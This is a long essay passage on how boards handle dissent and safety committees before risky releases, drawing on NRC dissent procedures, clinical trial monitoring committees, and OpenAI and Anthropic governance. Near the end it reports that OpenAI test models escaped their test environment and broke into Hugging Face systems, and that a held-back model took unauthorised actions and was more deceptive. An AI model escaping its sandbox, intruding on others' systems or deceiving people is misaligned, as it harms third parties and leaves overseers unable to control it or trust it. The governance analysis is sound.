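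Senior officials also tend to know less about the engineering than the people arguing. This matters less when the dispute is about how much risk to accept. O'Connor and Griffin broadly agreed about what foam could do, and someone had to decide whether finishing the station was worth risking a shuttle. The Artemis II dispute was mostly about how a material behaves, and an Administrator has no special ability to settle that. A board should therefore use the joint document to find out which kind of dispute it has. It can send a factual question to independent specialists and a question about acceptable risk to a higher authority.

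An engineer can appeal to the chief executive and then to the board, but the two alarmed directors have only the stockholders above them. The stockholders can replace directors, but they are poorly suited to settling the disagreement because they usually can't see confidential test results and they stand to profit from the launch. The board has to choose some other authority, preferably before a disagreement arises.

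**A regulator** is the strongest choice where one exists, because it can stop a release even if the company objects. But it may depend on the company for information, and it may have no power over a new kind of product. It can also be slow to act, as when the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. Regulators' staff can disagree too, which is why the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has its own dissent procedures. Directors who contact a regulator without permission may breach confidentiality, so the board's rule should give them permission in advance.

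A parent foundation can also overrule a board if it controls enough votes, as OpenAI's nonprofit parent does. Such a parent has no stockholders to satisfy, but it may still depend on the company's profits. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about three quarters of the votes in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. In October 2025, seven of the company's directors, including the chair, announced they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation, which wanted faster changes as the company lost ground in the obesity drug market. This shows that a foundation can replace a board quickly, but this one was pressing for better commercial results. A parent is also of little use if the same people sit on both boards.

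An outside panel is easier to set up, but most panels can only advise. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, but NASA can reject its advice. SatNews' *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026) reports that in October the panel urged NASA to review its plans for landing on the Moon because the landers need so much refuelling.

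A company could give a panel more power through a consent contract like the one described earlier. Besides the data access and deadline that any outside reviewer needs, the contract should name the members before any dispute begins and fix their pay regardless of what they decide. The panel should report how its members voted, so nobody has to pretend to agree. If the directors won't accept a binding outside decision, and no regulator has the power to make one, the two alarmed directors would do better to ask for a hold.

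## Recording dissent and protecting those who dissent

If a hold has expired and the higher authority has sided with the majority, the two alarmed directors can still put their objection in writing. A formal dissent doesn't stop the release, so a board can let a single member file one on very little evidence. A dissent is useful only if someone has to answer it and people aren't afraid to write it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for written dissent among its staff, and its studies of both are unusually frank.

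### Objecting to a draft

NRC staff pass draft documents round for approval, which they call concurrence. An employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a draft can refuse to approve it. In its directive on non-concurrence, NRC (2020) sets out these steps:

1. The employee discusses the objection informally. If that fails, they fill in a form, normally within five business days, giving their reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and an alternative.
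2. The employee's supervisor reads and signs the form, and can add comments.
3. A senior manager above the person who will sign the document takes charge and names a coordinator. The coordinator writes a summary of the issues, and the employee corrects it.
4. If the employee wants a written answer, the coordinator explains what the agency changed, or why it changed nothing.
5. The draft and the form go back to everyone whose approval the document needs. Anyone who has already approved it can change their mind.
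6. The senior manager makes the final decision, and the document goes out, with or without changes.

A non-concurrence normally holds up the document until the process is finished, however long that takes. In rare cases, the signer can issue the document earlier after contacting the head of the Office of Enforcement, which runs both dissent procedures. The employee has no veto and must still do any work that follows from the decision.

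The fifth step is the best one for a board to copy, because members who have already voted yes see the objection and the answer before anything is final. The weakest part is that the person who decides is in the same chain of command as the person whose document is in dispute.

### Objecting to a settled position

Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a Differing Professional Opinion against it. The current directive, NRC (2023), sets a time goal for each stage of the process.

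| Stage | What happens | Goal in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The programme's manager checks that the issue is eligible and isn't an old one without significant new information | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | The filer and the official who will decide look for an informal solution | 10 |
| Choosing a panel | The agency appoints experts, normally three, including one from the filer's list if there is one | 10 |
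| Panel report | The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the filer, investigates and makes recommendations | 75 |
| Decision | The head of the responsible office, or a deputy, decides and gives reasons | 30 |

These add up to 135 business days, or a little over six months. An employee who is still unsatisfied has 15 business days to appeal to the executive director, who runs the NRC's staff, or in some cases to the commissioners. Contractors can't appeal. The goal for an appeal is another 77 business days, so the whole process can take more than ten months even when every target is met.

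The panel's chair normally comes from a different office and can't be the filer's boss or boss's boss. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position. It must also ignore the filer's qualifications and possible motives, so that the investigation focuses on the evidence.

This procedure doesn't give the dissenter a veto either. The panel's report doesn't bind the official who decides, and filing an opinion doesn't suspend the agency's position. Managers can act at once if the danger looks immediate, but they can also carry on without waiting for the panel.

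Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both procedures. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. In 2013 he filed a Differing Professional Opinion asking the NRC to shut down the reactors until their owner had shown they were safe. The reactors kept running while the NRC reviewed and rejected his opinion and then, in September 2014, his appeal.

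When a case closes, the filer can ask the NRC to publish the file. Managers decide what to release, and the agency keeps the file for 30 years. Publication lets outsiders check the reply, which probably encourages managers to write a better one.

The 2023 directive was meant to speed up how the NRC handles dissent. It extended rapid resolution, introduced for non-concurrences in 2020, to Differing Professional Opinions. It also created a pool of specialists, called a Tiger Team, to help judge how urgent and serious an issue is. Deputies can now make decisions, and a panel for a simple case can have fewer than three members.

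Rapid resolution ends a case only if the filer agrees to withdraw it. But the NRC keeps withdrawn files for internal use and doesn't post them on the programme's website, so a filer who accepts a manager's promise gives up much of the visible record of the dissent. A board that settles a dissent informally should still record the claim and what the majority promised to do about it.

### How often dissent changes anything

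Staff rarely use either procedure. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) found 20 non-concurrence forms from March 2007 to March 2010. There may have been more, because nobody had tracked them. A search using the label that staff were supposed to use turned up only seven. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) put the number of Differing Professional Opinions at fewer than a dozen a year. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

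There seems to be no good figure for how many of these cases changed a decision. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), written for an internal review, recommended that the NRC start tracking which ones "made a positive difference". The non-concurrence process was then about twelve years old. Even a good count would miss disagreements that colleagues settled before anyone filled in a form.

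Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures and sorted them by who raised them. People who filed dissents mostly worried about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who ruled on them mostly worried about how long they took. The NRC's tracking data confirmed that cases were slow. Harrison made 20 recommendations, including smaller panels and the Tiger Team, and wanted the NRC to match its effort to an issue's importance without making dissents harder to file.

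Many of the people Harrison interviewed agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is reasonable for an employer, but a board that relies on dissent to prevent a catastrophe needs that dissent to change a decision occasionally.

### The 2025 call for faster answers

In June 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes new reactors, held a workshop for former Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioners, managers and staff. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, report that participants strongly supported the right to dissent but thought minor issues consumed too much time. Some Differing Professional Opinions, the NRC's formal dissents, had taken years.

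Lutz and Cole recommend narrowing each case at the start, finding out what the filer wants, and offering ways to settle it without a full review. Some filers only want the agency to record their view. They also recommend basing the amount of effort on how much the issue matters for safety. Their model is an existing NRC procedure that lets inspectors stop pursuing a question about a plant's licence once they find it has very little safety significance. Inspectors must record their reasons and can reopen the question if new information appears.

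Matching the depth of a review to the significance of the problem is sensible for most disputes, but people often disagree about how significant a problem is. An engineer who thinks a crack could destroy a reactor will get a quick, shallow review if a manager first classifies the crack as minor. The person who makes that first judgment should be independent of the decision, and the dissenter should be able to challenge it. A board could also require a full reply whenever the claimed harm is catastrophic, unless someone can show that the described accident couldn't happen.

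The NRC had already started much of this when Lutz and Cole wrote. It was preparing new guidance, developing a tool for judging safety significance, trying to resolve cases faster and reorganising its management. Lutz and Cole also wanted filers of Differing Professional Opinions to approve a summary of their concern, as non-concurring employees do, but the 2023 directive already required panels to agree on the summary with the filer.

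### Fear of harm to careers

A 1994 survey found that only 25 percent of NRC respondents thought the climate for filing a Differing Professional Opinion was favourable. Some called filing one "suicidal to your career". The NRC included these results in a study of reprisal, which it released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015, although most of the gain came before 2009. But in 2015 about a third of staff still thought that using the two procedures harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know whether it did. About 62 percent were willing to use the procedures and 15 percent were not. Of those who were unwilling, 82 percent gave fear of negative consequences as a reason.

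It is much harder to tell how often dissenters were punished. The inspector general's auditors found that three people received lower performance ratings in the period after filing a non-concurrence, but they found nothing in the appraisals linking the lower ratings to the filings. In any year, some people's ratings fall, so the auditors would have learned more by comparing the filers with similar colleagues who hadn't filed.

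The NRC also surveyed people who had filed dissents, but blacked out many of the results before releasing the study. Lochbaum obtained one of the missing pages. Everyone who answered the 2016 survey about Differing Professional Opinions reported a negative consequence, though there may have been only one respondent.

The NRC study counted about five reports of reprisal over three years. This could mean that reprisal was rare or that its victims kept quiet. The study suggested reasons for keeping quiet, including the chance that a complaint would reach the managers it was about. It also argued that a false belief that reprisal occurs does damage, because it stops people from raising concerns.

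Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin' at the NRC*, compared the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant where workers found severe damage to the reactor vessel's lid in 2002. The NRC kept the plant shut until 2004, partly because its owner hadn't done enough to repair its safety culture. In a survey there, 70 percent of workers felt free to raise concerns with management. In the NRC's own 2012 survey, 69 percent of staff were willing to use its dissent procedures. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough, but the NRC's result was no better than that of the plant it had faulted.

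The law also protected NRC staff less clearly than the industry's workers. The Energy Reorganization Act forbids nuclear employers from retaliating against people who raise safety concerns, but Labor Department guidance suggested that the department probably couldn't investigate such complaints against the NRC. Staff could complain elsewhere, including to the federal Office of Special Counsel, but in 2018 the NRC had no specific process for handling reprisals against dissenters. Congress then required the NRC to report on its response to the study, and the 2023 directive refers staff to a dedicated procedure for retaliation complaints.

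### Directors who vote no

Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read the board minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on 2.5 percent of the issues they discussed, and management presented a single option 99 percent of the time.

The boards asked for more information or an update on 8 percent of issues, and took some initiative on another 8 percent or so. Executives may also have dropped proposals they expected the board to reject. But a director on such a board would rarely see a colleague vote no, and might reasonably hesitate to be the first.

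Chinese stock exchanges require listed companies to disclose when independent directors dissent, which lets researchers track what happens to them afterwards. Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao (2016) studied votes from 2004 to 2012 in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*. Directors with more reason to care about their future careers were more likely to dissent. Directors who dissented went on to gain more seats on other boards and faced a lower risk of punishment by regulators.

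This is encouraging, but directors probably choose when to object, so a director who objects won't necessarily benefit. These dissents were also public by law, so other companies knew about them. A director whose objection stays in confidential minutes can't build a reputation on it.

In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2016), Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna used Chinese data and found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, and in the 60 days before they left the board themselves. If directors wait until they have little to lose, a board may not hear the objection until after it has made the decision.

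Ordinary employees have more to fear. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined big American corporate frauds. In 82 percent of cases where a named employee exposed the fraud, the employee alleged that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These people publicly accused their employers of fraud, so the figure is probably much too high for engineers who file an internal dissent, but it helps explain why they might worry.

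### Dissent at AI developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's rules for developing and releasing AI models that could be dangerous. Under the version adopted in October 2024, staff can anonymously report possible breaches to the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to send any report about that executive to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI had been criticised for such agreements in May 2024, and released former employees from them.

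Anthropic's reporting channel is for breaches of the policy. An engineer who thinks the company has followed every rule but is still about to release something dangerous has no breach to report. That engineer needs a dissent procedure, which should let staff disagree with a decision without accusing anyone of misconduct.

SB 53, the California law on AI safety frameworks, is somewhat broader. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of the most serious AI safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

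The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally show the reports to their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The law probably wouldn't protect the two alarmed directors, because outside directors usually aren't employees. It also doesn't protect reports made to journalists or to private organisations that test AI models.

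That second gap may matter in a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", having concluded after an investigation that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, the three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

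Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have good reasons to restrict what its staff tell outsiders, and a safety researcher can break those restrictions while doing useful work. The best evidence would be the written rules on talking to METR, what the researchers sent, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar messages from others. Without these, nobody outside the company can say with much confidence whether the dismissals were fair.

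The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could be true even if every dismissal was justified, because colleagues who don't know what could get them dismissed will avoid saying even things that are allowed. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety that he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, and that an earlier warning to the board about poor security had counted against him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

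A company can prevent some of these disputes by writing down which outside evaluators its staff may contact and what they may share. It should also have someone outside management review any plan to dismiss, demote or move a person who has recently dissented. The reviewer should ask whether the company would do the same to someone who had never objected, and shouldn't protect people from the consequences of real misconduct.

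### What to write down

A useful record of dissent contains the claim, the evidence, the reply and a date for review. The table uses the earlier gas valve example, with some added details.

| Part | Entry that helps nobody | Entry that others can check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The valve raises safety concerns | The shutoff valve can stick in cold weather and fill a house with gas |
| Evidence | Test results were mixed | It failed in three of forty tests, all below freezing, and the results are attached |
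| Reply | Management has considered the matter | The supplier replaced the spring, and the new valve passed forty cold tests in a row |
| Date for looking back | The company will continue to monitor performance | On 1 March the board will compare faults in the first thousand homes with both sides' predictions |

The dissenter should approve the summary of their claim, as happens at the NRC, so that the majority can't substitute one that is easier to answer. Someone who didn't recommend the release should write the reply, and the board should read it before the release goes ahead.

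The dissenter should also be able to respond once to the reply, because it can be specific but inadequate. For example, the reply might be that a valve passed forty cold tests in a row, but a valve that sticks in 7 percent of cold tests would do that about 5 percent of the time. If sticking could kill a family, the dissenter could reasonably ask for several hundred tests.

One named person should be responsible for returning the record to the board on the agreed date. The board then adds what happened, even if the dissenter was wrong. Over the years, these records would give the board a rough idea of how often each member raises false alarms, which it needs to decide how many alarms should trigger a delay.

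### When the record changes nothing

Recording dissent can easily become a substitute for dealing with it. The inspector general's auditors interviewed people who had used the non-concurrence process. Some managers who had signed the disputed documents thought the process succeeded if someone merely raised a differing view, while some employees who had filed the objections thought it succeeded only if management also considered that view.

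A written objection can protect a director legally, so a cautious director might file one against every risky release without expecting anyone to act on it. The majority would soon stop reading these objections. Requiring each objection to name a specific danger and request an action would discourage this, because it would rule out statements such as "I want it noted that I had doubts."

A board can check its own record by counting how many dissents led to another test, a smaller release, a clearer warning or any other change. Most dissents shouldn't stop a release, but suppose one in five deserves at least a small change. Twenty dissents in a row would then deserve no change only about 1 percent of the time, so a board that made no changes after twenty should suspect that it isn't listening. Five in a row would deserve no change about a third of the time, so a board with only a few dissents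 can't learn much from the count and should read the replies to them.

The majority also needs a reason to reply on time. A board could adopt a rule that if a dissent describes a specific catastrophic danger and has no written reply by the day of the release, the release waits up to five business days for one. As with a hold, each stated danger should trigger this delay only once per release.

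## Setting up a safety committee that can stop a release

The two alarmed directors found a danger in test results that everyone else had read, though nobody had asked them to look for one. A safety committee has the job of looking for such dangers, and it may also have the power to stop a release that most of the board wants. A board that sets one up has five choices to make.

| Choice | Weak version | Strong version |
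|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes members | The chief executive | An outside body, for fixed terms |
| What members may see | Management's summary | The raw results and the people who ran the tests |
| Whether they advise or decide | They make a private recommendation | No release goes ahead without their approval |
| How they vote | Nobody has written it down | A stated threshold, with a rule for ties and absences |
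| Who works for them | Nobody | Their own analysts, on a budget management can't cut |

A committee with every setting in the right-hand column holds a veto. This brings the usual problems of vetoes, and nobody can easily correct the committee's mistakes, so the strong version isn't always better.

Moving the decision to a smaller group also loses information. Suppose two members of a three-person committee can stop a release, and each member, like the directors in the earlier calculation, objects to 70 percent of dangerous products and 20 percent of safe ones. The committee will stop 78 percent of dangerous releases and 10 percent of safe ones. The full board, if three of its seven directors can stop a release, would stop 97 percent and 15 percent. But if time, data and staff improve each committee member's rates to 90 percent and 5 percent, the committee will also stop 97 percent of dangerous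 releases, and fewer than 1 percent of safe ones. A committee is therefore worth having mainly if its members know more than the other directors, and a board should probably settle their access and staff before it debates their formal powers.

### Committees that monitor clinical trials

In most large drug trials, some patients get the new drug, others get a placebo or an older treatment, and neither they nor their doctors know which. Somebody has to check during the trial whether the drug is harming people. But a sponsoring company that could watch the results come in might be tempted to change the trial in response. In 1967 a committee led by the statistician Bernard Greenberg advised the US National Heart Institute to have outside experts review its large trials while they were running.

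Today this is the job of a data monitoring committee. It usually has three to seven members, mostly doctors who know the disease, and at least one statistician. The sponsor normally appoints them, but they shouldn't have a serious financial stake in the outcome, and a written charter fixes their duties before the first review. A review goes roughly like this:

1. A statistician who has no other role in the trial prepares a report for the committee.
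2. The committee meets the sponsor in an open session to discuss practical matters, such as how many patients have joined.
3. The sponsor leaves. In a closed session, members see the unblinded data, meaning the results for each treatment separately.
4. They compare the results with stopping limits that the trial's designers set in advance.
5. They advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial, usually without revealing the results unless they want it to stop.

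The stopping limits are needed because each additional review adds another chance of mistaking luck for a real effect. If researchers review a trial of a useless drug five times at even intervals, and stop as soon as a result passes the usual 5 percent test, they will find an effect that isn't there about 14 percent of the time. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that are very strict at first and then relax. With five reviews, stopping at the first one requires a result that chance alone would produce about once in 200,000 trials, while the last review uses nearly the ordinary standard. Trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The limits are only guides, since committee members may see a danger that no limit covers.

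A company can't copy all of this, because a trial produces comparable results month after month, while a board may have to decide once about a disaster that has never happened. But a company that releases a product in stages can set a stopping limit. Suppose it first sells the gas valve from the earlier example to 200 homes. The satisfied directors expect faults in 1 percent of homes, and the alarmed ones expect them in 5 percent. If the committee must halt sales at the sixth fault, it will do so about 94 percent of the time if the alarmed directors are right and less than 2 percent of the time if the satisfied ones are. A stopping limit works only if the company can survive finding the faults in use, so it wouldn't help if the first fault could kill thousands of people.

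Members of a monitoring committee sometimes disagree. In one trial of the Women's Health Initiative, 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy took either oestrogen or a placebo to test whether the hormone would prevent heart disease. By late 2003 it had not, and it was causing about 12 extra strokes a year for every 10,000 women, although it also prevented some hip fractures. The committee could not agree on whether to stop. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which was paying for the trial, reviewed the data itself and ended the treatment in February 2004, about a year early. The split did little harm because the NIH had the authority to decide and had no product to sell. When the sponsor is the drug's maker, a divided committee leaves the decision to the company that has the most to gain from the drug.

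A committee can also disagree with the sponsor. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79 percent effective in a trial run mostly in the United States. The monitoring committee had seen newer results, and it wrote to the company and US health officials that the figure looked outdated and potentially misleading. The officials made the dispute public within hours, and AstraZeneca reported 76 percent later that week. The committee had no power to correct the announcement, but it could write to officials the company had to answer to. Advice works fairly well in drug trials partly because a sponsor who ignores it will eventually have to show the data to a regulator. A company in an unregulated industry faces no such check, so its committee needs either the power to stop releases or the right to take its advice outside the company.

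### OpenAI's committee on paper

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and they used it to specify the powers of the company's existing Safety and Security Committee. A nonprofit controls the public benefit corporation that builds and sells OpenAI's models.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and has an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The nonprofit must also notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

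The power to go beyond the thresholds is valuable because a company can set thresholds only for dangers it has thought of. A director who finds a danger missing from the company's framework has a weak case under company law, as described earlier, but this committee could act on the danger.

The agreement also bars the committee's members and the company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. They may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A committee under this rule should therefore ignore the $20 million that a month's delay cost the company in the earlier example. It should still count what the public loses by waiting, which might be little for a slightly better chatbot and a lot for a model that speeds up medical research.

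The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and can't sit on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the safety information its directors receive. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Delaware secured similar terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), within a year at least two directors, including Kolter, would have to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

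Managers make the ordinary decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, refers to the older framework for details of who approves a release. The board's committee also receives material changes to the newer framework "for oversight", which is less than a right to approve them.

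### OpenAI's committee in practice

In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff at two advocacy groups, quotes the testimony.

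This is better evidence than anything in the agreements because it shows that the committee has slowed releases. The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Management may have found the requests convincing, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept. OpenAI hasn't said which models were delayed or why, so outsiders can't tell.

The two groups regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, so they aren't neutral, but their main complaints in September were about facts that OpenAI could easily correct. Apart from Kolter, every director of the nonprofit also sat on the company's board. Two of those directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined in July and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. The committee's members were part-time directors, and there was no public sign that they had any staff. OpenAI had not published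 the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

The lack of staff may be the most serious of these problems, because a small committee depends heavily on knowing more than other directors. It should also be the easiest to fix, because the nonprofit's board makes the final decision about what resources it needs. But nearly all of the board's members also direct the company from which they would be demanding those resources.

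A committee can also act too late if it concentrates on releases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told OpenAI's safety committee about these earlier warnings. The committee has authority over development as well as release, so it could have stepped in if it knew about them. A board should list the kinds of incident that staff must report to its committee and set a deadline, in hours, for each report.

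OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the break-in. The company also seems to see the nonprofit's role differently than its critics do. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. This reasonably describes where the researchers work, but it is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives the nonprofit the final check on safety.

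In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. If the assessors report to the committee as well as to management, they could partly make up for the committee's lack of staff.

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It had not done so by September, and it isn't clear whether it has since.

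The Preparedness Framework was also out of date. OpenAI had announced the current version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 and had promised to review it at least once a year. By September 2026 it still described the old corporate structure and left out the committee's power to halt releases. It also had no specific safeguards for models at the "Critical" level, its highest category of danger, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August the company paused its largest planned training run and said it was preparing another version of the framework.

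On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking ability. The overview lists many new safeguards, including stricter isolation and wider monitoring, but doesn't mention the committee. Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its training practices. It is unclear whether the company has since replaced the Preparedness Framework. Safeguards that a company invents for one launch may still work, but a committee that wants to refuse a release is in a stronger position if it can point to a standard that existed before the argument began.

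Then, on 28 September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but also more likely to do things nobody had authorised. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

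OpenAI didn't say who decided on the delay. Since an executive announced it, and OpenAI's leadership normally makes these decisions, management probably decided on its own. Management deserves credit for this, because the delay came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. But the delay is little evidence of whether the committee could stop a model that management badly wanted to release.

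Jackson argues that no private company should decide whether to release a model, because each one gains by selling the best model and a competitor may exploit any delay. Jackson seems right about the incentives. A committee bound to consider only the mission may partly remove those incentives within the company, but it can't stop a competitor from releasing a similar model the following week.

### Anthropic's policy and its Trust

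Anthropic relies more on its executives. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally decide whether the company can go ahead with a model.

The policy requires approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in one kind of case. This applies when Anthropic wants to proceed with a model that carries serious risk and justifies doing so largely by arguing that competitors are already creating much the same risk, so holding back would achieve little. The Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. When Anthropic set it up in 2023, the plan was for trustees to pick their own successors and eventually choose a majority of the board.

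It makes sense to be careful about accepting this argument, because every developer can use it at once. If three companies each release a dangerous model because the other two are about to, each may be right that its own release adds little risk, yet all three would be safer if none released. Executives who compete every day are badly placed to notice this, and trustees who own no shares are somewhat better placed.

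The weak point is deciding which cases qualify. Executives who want to avoid a vote could justify the release mainly by the model's safeguards and mention competitors only briefly. As with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's attempts to sort disputes by importance, much depends on who does the sorting. The Trust can demand an outside review to check the executives' account without relying on them for evidence. A review doesn't stop a release, so it is most useful to demand one early.

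Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. It described this as a safeguard in case the arrangement failed. That is fair for an untested institution, but the Trust's independence therefore depends partly on who owns the shares.

That ownership changed when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The listing didn't in itself change who approves a release, but it changed the pressure on them. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, according to the Associated Press. If news of a delayed model lowered the share price by 1 percent, shareholders would lose more than $17 billion on paper, and directors would see the drop within minutes.

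The listing also makes it easier to sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. Stockholders previously needed a 2 percent stake, which would be worth about $35 billion at that price, but now $2 million of shares is enough. The change could help people who want more caution, but an investor angry about a delay could sue too, and either would find it very hard to win. A listed company also has to publish its charter and disclose amendments to it, so Anthropic could not quietly weaken any power the charter gives the Trust. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a separate document, which the company can revise much more easily.

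### How other developers decide

Most other AI developers leave the decision to management. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would still have scored only 52 percent. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to specify what would make them pause development, as the stopping limits in a clinical trial do.

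The frameworks these companies published in 2025 give some idea of who decides. Microsoft left the final decision on a risky model to executive officers or people they chose. Amazon sent the results of its safety tests to senior leaders, and Google DeepMind relied on internal councils. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had a Frontier AI Governance Board, which was a group of its own executives despite the name.

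OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in giving people outside management formal power over some releases. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company with a thorough document and a timid committee could score higher than one with a weaker document and a bolder committee. Written commitments still matter, because a committee can hardly enforce a limit that nobody has written down.

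### Releases that bypass the committee

A safety committee can stop a release only if the product is submitted to it. OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval, which the board gave later. Microsoft first denied to *The New York Times* that it had run the tests without prior approval, then acknowledged it in June 2024.

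A second case came up at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to earlier press accounts, the missing review was one by the Deployment Safety Board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, testified that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. The lawyer had asked Schizer to assume these facts, so his testimony isn't evidence that the events happened.

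Schizer's reasoning is sound whatever the facts were. If someone skips a review and nothing goes wrong, the next person has a reason to skip one too, and someone will eventually skip the review of a dangerous product.

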